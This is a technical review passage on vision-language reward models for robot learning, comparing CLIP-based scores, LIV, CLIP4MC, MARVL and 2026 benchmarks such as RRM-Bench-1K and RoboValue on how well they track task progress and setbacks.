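In Meta-World, fine-tuning CLIP with its own loss added 12.5 percentage points. This gain could come from familiarity with the simulator's images or from descriptions that fit its tasks. Replacing that loss with LIV's added another 14.6 points. Because the encoder, images and text stayed the same, neither the simulator's appearance nor the encoder's size can explain this second gain.

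But the planner evaluated each sequence only by its last frame. A score that changes unevenly during a sequence could still produce high success rates, so these rates are not direct evidence of a smoother curve.

In a separate experiment, policies learned to copy demonstrations using the encoder's image vectors for every frame, without the similarity score. Fine-tuning the encoder with CLIP's loss lowered the policies' success rate from 22% to 14% in the kitchen and from 19.4% to 16.4% in Meta-World, while LIV's loss raised it to 26.8% and 33.9%. These results are consistent with the uneven scores for earlier kitchen frames after fine-tuning with CLIP's loss. However, the drop in Meta-World is within the variation between runs, and CLIP's loss helped there when training started from random weights.

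The researchers also tested whether the planner depended on the task sentence. With random goals, the fine-tuned LIV model's success rate in the kitchen fell from 20% to zero, while the rate for R3M without fine-tuning rose from 8.8% to 12.1%. R3M had been trained to give higher scores to frames further apart in time, and they concluded that it rewarded almost any visible change. Training on the order of frames can therefore produce a score that rises for reasons that have little to do with the task.

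### Ranking the frames of a video

Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Video-Language Critic*, added a ranking loss to a video model built from CLIP. (This is VLC, the model that tended to rank failed attempts above successful ones in the ReWiND comparison.) CLIP encodes each frame separately, and another network reads the frame vectors in order together with the text vector and outputs a score. If $S_t$ is the score after the first $t$ frames, the loss for one video is roughly

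$$L = L_{\text{match}}+\alpha\sum_t\max(S_t-S_{t+1},\,0).$$

The first part matches whole videos with their captions, as CLIP does with images. The second, a ranking loss, adds a penalty whenever the score drops during a successful attempt. A score that stays flat throughout, or stays flat and then jumps at the end, incurs no penalty, so the ranking loss targets only noise.

To choose the design, the researchers used 2,700 successful and 1,600 failed attempts at picking up objects in a simulator called VLMBench. The model then had to identify the successful video among several that started from the same scene but reached for different objects. A version that compared separate video and text vectors by cosine similarity had an accuracy of 60.0%. Processing frames and text together in the network raised accuracy to 80.0%, and adding the ranking loss raised it to 88.4%.

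Removing the cosine similarity produced the larger gain. Alakuijala and colleagues suggest that compressing a video into one vector before comparing it with the text loses information about whether the task is complete. This supports the view that CLIP's frame vectors contain more information than the similarity score uses. The evidence for the ranking loss is weaker. There were only 19 test cases, so the 8.4-point gain amounts to fewer than two cases per run, and the researchers chose the weight $\alpha$ on those same cases. The test also measures whether the robot reached for the right object, not how much progress it had made.

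In Meta-World, the model was trained on 2,000 successful attempts and 1,600 failures, and its score was then added to a sparse reward. Over 25 tasks, average success rose from 58% to 78%, measured at the point where agents with a hand-written reward had learned each task. With a second model, trained on 698,000 recordings of real robots, almost none of which showed the robot used in Meta-World, success was 63%. In a test on six tasks missing from the training data, success was 72%, compared with 41% for the sparse reward alone.

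None of the agents used the same model without the ranking loss, so these results don't show how much that loss contributed. The closest comparison is with LOReL, a classifier that uses only the first and last frames. Its architecture and training details were matched as far as possible, and it reached 59% on the six new tasks. But its loss and number of frames both differed, and either could explain the gap.

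### Completion in a Minecraft encoder

Jiang, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft*, tried to build the degree of task completion into the matching loss. They started from the design of MineCLIP, a video-text encoder trained on narrated YouTube videos of Minecraft. MineCLIP gave similarly high rewards whenever the target, such as a cow, was anywhere in view. Their version, CLIP4MC, uses the target's size on screen as a proxy for completion, assuming that a player has to get close to the target before acting on it.

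The training data consisted of 640,000 clips with matching narration. CLIP4MC keeps the usual contrastive loss, but sometimes replaces the matching video with a random one from the same batch. The probability of a swap is

$$P_{\text{swap}} = 0.5\cdot\max\left(0,\;1-\frac{a}{a_0}\right),$$

where $a$ is the share of the image that the target covers and $a_0$ is a threshold. At half the threshold size, a quarter of the pairs are swapped. The researchers had first tried giving less weight to clips with small targets. This did not work, because the loss still pushed matching and mismatched pairs apart, only more slowly.

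The swaps make the text less likely to accompany a distant target, as the ideal formula requires. Even the highest swap rate only halves that likelihood, which lowers the ideal cosine by about 0.007 at CLIP's usual temperature, as in the sock example.

The cleanest comparison is with a MineCLIP model trained on the same cleaned clips without swaps. Each figure is an average over four runs.

| Task | Without swaps (%) | With swaps (%) |
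|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.4 | 84.5 |
| Shear a sheep | 71.6 | 74.6 |
| Fight a spider | 75.4 | 85.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 63.6 | 70.4 |
| Hunt a cow | 17.3 | 39.8 |
| Hunt a sheep | 33.0 | 45.9 |
| Hunt a pig | 14.1 | 30.6 |
| Hunt a chicken | 15.3 | 26.1 |

The swaps helped most with hunting, where animals run away and the agent has to chase them repeatedly. Average success on the four hunting tasks rose from about 20% to 36%, although results varied widely between runs. In recordings of a cow hunt, the correlation between the reward and the cow's size rose from 0.66 to 0.81.

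Of these remedies, this one comes closest to testing the caption explanation, because it changed only the rule for matching videos with texts and kept the architecture, clips and text the same. The score then followed that rule more closely, and agents learned better. But the text still didn't describe unfinished states, and the target's size on screen is a better measure of distance than of completion, since a cow fills the same part of the screen before and after the first blow.

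Cleaning the data also helped. Agents trained with the officially released MineCLIP model succeeded only 10% of the time on average in the hunting tasks. When hunting chickens, they tended to stare at the sky, which apparently earned them a high reward. Jiang and colleagues cleaned up the narration, kept clips that matched it well, and filtered for clips where the target was large. Their model was slightly worse at finding the right video for a text than one trained without the size filter, but after half a million steps its agents hunted cows successfully 15.6% of the time, compared with 0.7% for the other model's agents. By a million steps the rates were 17.3% and 12.1%, a difference well within the variation between runs. The early results suggest that better caption matching does not always give a better reward.

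### MARVL's four changes

Zhou and colleagues combined four changes in MARVL. First, they trained the encoder to separate the scene from the camera view. They used 500 images from random Meta-World attempts, showing scenes from several angles, and two copies of CLIP's image encoder, one for the scene and one for the view. A decoder had to reconstruct an image from the scene vector of one picture and the view vector of another, which it can do well only if the scene vector leaves out the camera angle. A further loss kept the scene vectors close to their instructions. The reward uses only the scene encoder.

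Without this training, agents consistently did worse. The trained encoder also gave a steady reward when the camera switched along an expert trajectory. But the training involved simulator images and task instructions as well as different views, so the gain could come from familiarity with Meta-World. The encoder also worked with a different robot in another simulator, Panda-Gym, where the untrained version did much worse, which counts against simple memorization. It is still unclear whether the encoder had learned to ignore the camera or had adapted to simulated robots in general.

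Second, MARVL divides each task into stages, each with its own sentence and goal picture. The program moves on when the current image is similar enough to the stage's goal picture. Third, it projects image vectors on the direction from start to goal. If $e_0$ is the vector of the starting image and $d$ is the goal vector minus $e_0$, the current vector $e_t$ becomes

$$e'_t = e_0+c_t\,d+(1-\alpha)\,\varepsilon_t.$$

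Here $c_t$ is how far the image has moved along the direction $d$, and $\varepsilon_t$ is the part of the change perpendicular to $d$. MARVL uses $\alpha = 0.8$, which leaves a fifth of $\varepsilon_t$ and so raises the signal-to-noise ratio, measured in squared lengths, by a factor of 25. A similar projection adjusts the text vector, and the reward is the cosine similarity between the two adjusted vectors.

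This resembles goal-baseline regularization, but the direction comes from two pictures instead of two sentences. Zhou and colleagues prove that projection can restore a steadily rising reward if $c_t$ rises with progress on average and the direction between the pictures matches the text well enough. The first condition assumes that the image vectors already contain the progress signal, so the proof shows how to remove noise from that signal but doesn't establish that CLIP has one. The goal picture also adds information that a text-only reward lacks.

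In plots of expert attempts, the projected score rose steadily while the original score fluctuated. The effect on agents is less clear. In the main ablation, removing either projection or the division into stages slowed learning but did not lower final success. In a separate drawer-opening test, turning projection off also lowered final performance. Very high values of $\alpha$ made the results less consistent, so some of what projection removes may be useful.

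The fourth change filters out low scores. The threshold $\theta$ is the 97th percentile of scores from the first 10,000 steps, and the reward becomes

$$r = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100(\tilde r-\theta)}},$$

where $\tilde r$ is the projected score. A score 0.03 above the threshold gives a reward of 0.95, and one 0.03 below gives 0.05. Unlike the hard threshold of Huang and colleagues, this one leaves some slope on both sides, but it flattens any progress well below $\theta$. Removing the filter slowed learning to open a door, and performance on the button task collapsed. This supports the view that false positives cause real harm, since the filter adds no information about progress.

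### Goal pictures drawn by an image model

MARVL normally uses goal pictures taken from the simulator. In another version, a language model divided the instruction into stages and an image-editing model drew a goal picture for each. On the button task, agents learned faster and reached a higher final success rate with the generated pictures than with simulator pictures. On other tasks, the generated pictures were competitive, though learning was less stable. Zhou and colleagues attribute the instability to visual errors in some pictures.

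They suggest that the generated pictures worked better because they came directly from the text. A simulator frame contains incidental details, such as the exact position of an arm, while a generated picture may show mainly what the sentence mentions. This would fit a preference for canonical end states, because an image model trained on captioned pictures probably tends to draw typical scenes.

But the experiment changed more than the pictures. The language model also wrote the sentences for the stages, which may have been clearer or divided the task at better points. The goal pictures were used both to set the direction of the projection and to determine when a stage was finished, so they could have helped by changing when the agent moved on. The researchers also measured how fast agents learned, not whether a canonical view of a finished task scored higher than an unusual view of the same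 state.

A better test would keep the stages and sentences fixed and change only the pictures. It could compare generated pictures with simulator frames, and typical views with unusual ones, with the pictures in each comparison equally similar to the text. If typical pictures still worked better, that would be evidence of a bias toward them that similarity to the text doesn't explain.

### Which explanations the changes support

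| Change | Explanation it supports | Main limit or confound |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-baseline regularization | Irrelevant image details obscure the finished pose | No measure of progress |
| Larger encoder in Playhouse | Weak encoders misjudge finished tasks | Thresholded reward hides progress |
| LIV's loss in place of CLIP's | Matching only end states neglects the middle | Planner scored only last frames |
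| Joint scoring in Video-Language Critic | The cosine loses information in the vectors | Test concerned the choice of object |
| Swapped pairs in CLIP4MC | The pairing of text and images shapes the score | Size on screen stood in for completion |
| MARVL's scene encoder | Unfamiliar images or camera views distort the score | New images, text and views together |
| MARVL's projection | The vectors contain a progress signal hidden by noise | Goal pictures added information |
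| Generated goal pictures | Possibly a preference for canonical pictures | Stage sentences changed too |

LIV's loss and CLIP4MC's swaps give the best evidence about the caption explanation, because each comparison kept the encoder's design, images and text fixed. The results indicate that the way text is paired with images during training affects how useful the score is. The score became more useful without any new descriptions of half-finished tasks, so these results are not evidence that web captions lack the necessary words.

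These results also limit two of the rival explanations, as LIV's steadier curves on real video did. Neither gain required a larger encoder, and LIV's did not require several frames. It is harder to judge how much unrealistic images matter, because nearly every method that adapted an encoder to a simulator also gave it new text or a new loss. The gain from fine-tuning CLIP with its own loss in Meta-World comes closest to isolating the effect of familiarity with the images, but the encoder also learned the simulator's task descriptions at the same time.

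## Benchmarks of later robot reward models

Newer robot reward models usually read a whole video with a generative vision-language model, and many of them learn from recordings of robots. On benchmarks from 2026, the best ones are good at identifying finished attempts but unreliable at judging what happens before the finish. CLIP-style rewards draw a similar complaint, but some of the newer models' errors can't occur with a single-frame similarity score.

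### GVL, RoboReward and Robometer

GVL needs no additional training. It shows a generative model the frames of a video in random order, labels the opening frame as 0% complete, and asks for a completion percentage for each of the others. A program then puts the answers back in video order. Shuffling prevents the model from producing a plausible curve just by counting upward, which it could do if it saw the frames in order.

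*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) trains two models to grade a finished episode from 1 to 5. Public robot datasets consist mainly of successful demonstrations, so the researchers had to create many of the failures used in training. They kept a successful video but changed the instruction, so that the robot's actions were wrong or nearly right for the new instruction. They also cut videos short, so that the robot completed only part of the task. The two models ranked first and fourth among 22 on the researchers' own benchmark of 2,831 real-robot episodes.

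Lee and colleagues chose grades after comparing three kinds of learned reward on simulated tasks. Agents did almost as well with a learned progress score, whether continuous or in five steps, as with the true reward. They did clearly worse with a learned yes-or-no judgment. More accurate rewards also led to better agents, with a correlation of 0.83, whereas Huang and colleagues had concluded that accuracy on recordings doesn't guarantee a good agent. The results may differ because Lee and colleagues' agents started from a policy that had already learned from demonstrations, so they had less need to explore and fewer chances to run into errors in the reward.

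*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to predict the progress in each frame, whether the task is finished, and which of two videos does the task better. The model learned from more than a million recordings, mostly of robots. For a successful video of $T$ frames, the target for progress at frame $t$ is $t/T$. Failed attempts often have no progress labels, so the model learns from them by comparison with better attempts. Training also includes videos with a stretch played backward, as in ReWiND, and the progress target falls during that stretch. In other training examples, a video is paired with the instruction for a different task, and the target stays at zero.

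### Value-order correlation

A common test of these models is value-order correlation, or VOC, the same kind of correlation with time that the ReWiND researchers measured. For a successful video with scores $v_i$ at times $t_i$,

$$\text{VOC} = \operatorname{corr}\big((v_1,\dots,v_N),\,(t_1,\dots,t_N)\big)$$

Any score that rises with time gets a high VOC, and a score that measures only elapsed time and ignores the video gets a perfect 1. Some researchers calculate VOC from the ranks of the scores, so the size of each rise doesn't matter either. The invented drawer score with 91% of its rise in the second half of the task would get a perfect VOC this way. Calculating VOC without ranks is stricter, but it can still give a high value to a score that jumps only once.

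VOC also gives an advantage to models trained on elapsed time. Robometer reached 0.94 on unfamiliar scenes, compared with 0.88 for RoboReward. But Robometer's training target for successful videos, $t/T$, is exactly what VOC compares the scores with. The result shows that Robometer can estimate this fraction for new videos, but not how it would score a robot that stopped making progress or undid its work.

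### RRM-Bench-1K

The survey of 114 reward models by Liang and colleagues includes a benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, built around such cases. Its 1,117 videos show five types of real robot attempting 52 tasks under learned policies, so the failures happened naturally. Four sets of videos separate success from the things that usually accompany it:

- Motion without effect: the robot wipes with an empty gripper, or presses a switch that doesn't flip.
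- Broken constraints: it moves the wrong object, uses the wrong destination or skips a required step.
- Achievements later lost: it shelves a book and then knocks over the shelf.
- Hidden evidence: the camera doesn't show the part of the scene that decides the matter.

Annotators marked every completion, failed attempt and loss. A program turned these marks into a reference score that rises when the robot achieves something and falls when the achievement is undone. The researchers checked whether each evaluator's score moved in the same direction as the reference score from one second to the next. The reference score changed 17,381 times, and 1,702 of those changes were decreases.

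About half of those falls in the reference score (863) occur because the reference gives temporary credit while the robot attempts a step and removes it if the attempt fails. An evaluator that never gave this credit has none to remove, but the test counts its unchanged score as a miss. Low detection rates may therefore partly reflect how the labels assign credit.

The study tested 27 evaluators, including seven general-purpose models. The general-purpose models received two kinds of query. In one, the model receives the whole video in order and outputs a completion percentage for each second. In the other, it receives two frames a second apart and outputs whether the later one is closer to the goal or further from it.

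### Good final scores, missed setbacks

The evaluators did best on final scores. In the 28 tasks where some attempts got further than others, the attempt that GPT-6.1 Sol gave the highest final score was the most complete 85% of the time, compared with 44% for a random choice. Among the tenth of attempts that each evaluator scored highest, the share that were complete was 100% for Robometer, 93% for RoboReward and 87% for GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 47% in a random selection.

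Some evaluators scored final states less accurately. Liang and colleagues took 34 failed attempts with ineffective motion or broken constraints, and counted how many received a final score at or above the median for completed attempts at the same task. The count was 2 for GPT-6.1 Sol, 3 for Robometer, 4 for Claude Opus 5.5, and 17 for VLAC-Cut, a model trained on robot videos with labeled failures and recoveries.

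Scores during an attempt were much less reliable. The ranking column in the next table shows how well final scores order attempts at the same task, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

| Evaluator | VOC | Ranking of final states | Falls detected (%) | Predicted falls that were real (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.90 | 0.70 | 24 | 74 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, pairs of frames | – | – | 36 | 33 |
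| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.93 | 0.65 | 24 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, pairs of frames | – | – | 33 | 26 |
| VLAC-Cut | 0.70 | 0.26 | 27 | 28 |
| Robometer | 0.83 | 0.47 | 26 | 18 |
| RoboReward | 0.81 | 0.31 | 4 | 21 |
| GVL with Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.79 | 0.27 | 42 | 17 |
| Elapsed time only | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0 | – |

Every evaluator either missed most of the falls or predicted many that didn't happen. RoboReward detected almost none, partly because its five grades are too coarse to register most changes, and its grade stayed the same through 73% of them. But Lee and colleagues designed it to grade whole attempts, and the benchmark applied it to successive portions of a video, treating each as a finished episode.

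Most of the other specialized models' predictions changed too often. While the task was advancing, the median model predicted a fall 25% of the time. This resembles the noise in CLIP's curves. A predictor that always predicts a rise beat 9 of the 18 specialized single-camera models on a measure that weights rises and falls equally.

Frame order also affected the results. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a VOC of 0.89 when given the frames in order and 0.79 when given them shuffled, as in GVL. The gap may come from the information the order provides, though shuffled frames are also harder to follow.

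### Placing an object in the wrong place

The evaluators detected some setbacks much better than others. All the general-purpose models predicted that progress had fallen more often than usual when the robot dropped something or failed to release it properly. They did so hardly more often than usual after the robot put an object in the wrong place. They detected between 4% and 35% of these placement errors when judging pairs of frames, and at most 6% when given the whole video. Robometer responded more clearly, but no specialized model detected more than half.

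Liang and colleagues explain that a drop looks like a setback, while a wrong placement looks like progress unless the evaluator checks the destination against the instruction. In one video, a robot puts a product in the wrong basket, and Claude Opus 5.5's score rises to full completion. VLAC-Cut's score ends near zero, so the video contains enough evidence to detect the error. In another video, a robot makes the motion of watering a plant without watering it, and Claude Opus 5.5 and five other evaluators keep their scores the same or raise them.

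Robometer's training may explain why such errors persist. Pairing a video with another task's instruction teaches the model to tell tasks apart, but doing the right task with the wrong basket gets only one detail wrong. Similarly, videos played backward teach it that reversed motion means lost progress, but a real accident, such as dropping a cup, runs forward in time.

Some models responded more clearly to accidents that undid an earlier achievement. Robometer detected 55% of these cases, VLAC-Cut 15% and RoboReward none. The exact percentages mean little because there were only 66 cases, from seven attempts.

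### Views that hide the result

Of the 26 single-camera evaluators, 24 were less accurate when the camera view hid part of the evidence. When the view showed nothing of the task, six of the seven general-purpose models still output "closer to the goal" for 55% to 99% of frame pairs.

The query partly explains those answers, because it required a choice between "closer" and "further", with no option for "unchanged" or "can't tell". When the same models scored the whole video, they could keep the percentage constant, and they mostly did. The forced answers are therefore not good evidence of false confidence, but an agent trained on them would still get a misleading reward.

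Extra cameras can supply evidence missing from a single view. On 205 sets of videos from three synchronized cameras, GPT-6.1 Sol's score for judging direction rose from 0.64 to 0.73 when it saw all three views of each pair. This score also beat a majority vote over its separate judgments of the three views, so the model was combining information across views.

### A similarity score in RoboValue

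RRM-Bench-1K has no results for a plain CLIP score. The survey classifies VLM-RM but doesn't include it among the 27 evaluators. *RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) offers a closer comparison, testing LIV's image-text cosine similarity and newer models on 15 simulated and 20 real tasks for two-armed robots. However, LIV had extra training on kitchen videos, so it isn't the original CLIP.

Two of their tests correct for the weakness of VOC. Cycle-VOC plays a successful video forward and then backward, so the score should rise and then fall. Memory-VOC uses long tasks in which similar-looking scenes recur at different stages. A model that only tracked elapsed time would also get a perfect score on Memory-VOC, so a high Memory-VOC is informative only together with a high Cycle-VOC.

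They also measured whether a score moves steadily:

$$\text{stability} = \frac{|v_N-v_1|}{\sum_i|v_{i+1}-v_i|}\times(\text{share of the time in which the score changes})$$

The fraction is small if the score fluctuates a lot compared with its total rise, and the other factor is small if the score stays flat. Stability therefore penalizes both faults that people attribute to CLIP-style rewards between start and finish. The calculation of the fraction first averages a few scores at each end of the video.

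| Score | Success scores above failure (%) | VOC | Cycle-VOC | Memory-VOC | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 52 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| LIV | 54 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| RoboReward, 8B | 31 | 0.83 | 0.43 | 0.82 | – |
| Robometer | 81 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.06 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 90 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.19 |
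| Elapsed time only | 51 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

LIV was close to random on every measure, including the comparison of successful and failed attempts. These results are consistent with the noise in earlier plots, but not with the idea that a similarity score recognizes the finished state and is vague only about the stages before it. LIV's cosine changes with almost any change in the picture, so a stability of 0.03 means that its net change was only about 3% of its total movement up and down.

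The averages combine very different results across tasks. In simulation, LIV's VOC ranged from −0.37 for making toast to 0.76 for hanging mugs. The score also didn't always follow progress and recognize the finish equally well on the same task. For hanging mugs, where the score rose most steadily, successful attempts ended with a higher score than failed ones only 48% of the time. For putting bottles in a dustbin, they did so 92% of the time, but the VOC was only 0.43. A designer using this score would need to check both abilities separately for each task.

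LIV's VOC and Cycle-VOC are equal because its score depends on one frame. When the video runs backward, the score takes the same values in reverse order, so it falls exactly as much as it rose. A single-frame score can't follow elapsed time unless something in the picture shows the time, but a model that takes video as input can. RoboReward's Cycle-VOC implies a correlation of about zero in the backward half. TOPReward, which uses the probability that a generative model answers "True" when asked if the task is complete, did worse. Its larger version had a VOC of 0.94 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.25, so its score tended to keep rising while the task was being undone.

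The test that compares successes with failures counts a tie as an error, and a model with five grades produces many ties, so RoboReward's score of 31% doesn't mean that it preferred failures. Flora-Rewarder also grades from 1 to 5, but Liu and colleagues averaged its grades, weighted by their probabilities, to get a continuous score. Flora-Rewarder put success ahead of failure 90% of the time, with a stability of 0.25. It has more parameters than RoboReward and was trained differently, so the averaging is only one possible reason for its higher score.

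Even the best models had trouble scoring mistakes and corrections. GPT-6.1 Sol raised its score 89% of the time after a robot successfully corrected an error, but lowered it only 48% of the time after a failed correction. Many of the models raised scores for attempted corrections more readily than they lowered them when the attempts failed.

Tests that changed the instruction but kept the video the same showed a similar lack of detail. Robometer gave the correct instruction a larger rise in score than instructions for other tasks in 82% of cases. When the alternatives changed only an object, action, placement or constraint, it ranked the correct instruction first in 29% of cases, compared with 53% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 6% for LIV.

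### Frames that look alike

Robometer scored 0.02 on RoboValue's memory test, although it receives eight frames from the video so far. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem in *ProgressCompass*, using 24 tasks where the current frame alone can't show how far the robot has got. For example, the robot may have to press a button eight times, carry blocks back to places that are no longer marked, or insert tubes in a fixed order.

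Such tasks limit the accuracy of any single-frame score, regardless of training data. Suppose the scene looks identical before each of eight button presses. The correct progress values are 0%, 12.5% and so on up to 87.5%, but the score has to be the same each time. Even the best single value is wrong by 25 percentage points on average at those moments. A perfectly trained CLIP would still make this error, because one frame doesn't show how many times the button has been pressed.

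Models that take the history as input could avoid the problem, but often don't. The five reward models in the study had average errors between 15.6 and 31.0 points, and Robometer's was 25.4. In the button example, one model gave nearly the same value to several presses. When the researchers replaced the overall instruction with a description of the current step, and placed that step at its true position on the progress scale, the errors fell to between 3.4 and 6.7 points.

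They conclude that the models can estimate progress but lack the right context. Much of the improvement, though, may come from giving the models each step's position. The episodes average 4.6 steps, so if the steps are equally long, each covers about 22 points. Always guessing the middle of the correct step would give an average error of only about 5 points. When each step started from the model's own previous estimate instead, Robometer's error was 11.4, still less than half of its original error. The error of another model, ProgressLM, fell only from 18.0 to 16.7.

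Zhang and colleagues then had general-purpose models identify the current step and check when it was finished, while an unchanged reward model scored progress within that step. This reduced the error by 63% without anyone supplying the steps by hand. The reward model had evidently lacked a record of completed steps, which could be provided without retraining it.

### Whether it is the same weakness

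The later models share some faults with CLIP-style rewards, such as noisy scores and credit for things that merely accompany success. The door-opening robot exploited this kind of error by holding its gripper where it would have been after opening the door, and a robot rewarded for filling the wrong basket could do so too. But a model can make either error without scoring canonical end states higher.

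A preference for typical finished scenes would predict the wrong score curve in some videos. In one, a robot repeatedly tried to put flowers in a vase, and two stayed there, leaving the task half done. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose each time the robot carried a flower and fell when the carrying ended, whether or not the flower stayed in the vase, and it finished near zero. With that preference, the score should have been higher when flowers stood in the vase than when the gripper held one.

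The training of these models also suggests other causes for their errors. Robometer's training target on successful videos was elapsed time, and RoboReward has too few grades to register small steps. Captions might still contribute, because both models build on a general-purpose model whose earlier training probably included captioned web images. None of these benchmarks tests this by changing the captions, and none compares usual and unusual views of the same finished state. The paired views in RRM-Bench-1K come closest to this comparison, but they differ in how much of the evidence the camera shows, not in how often people take pictures from that angle.
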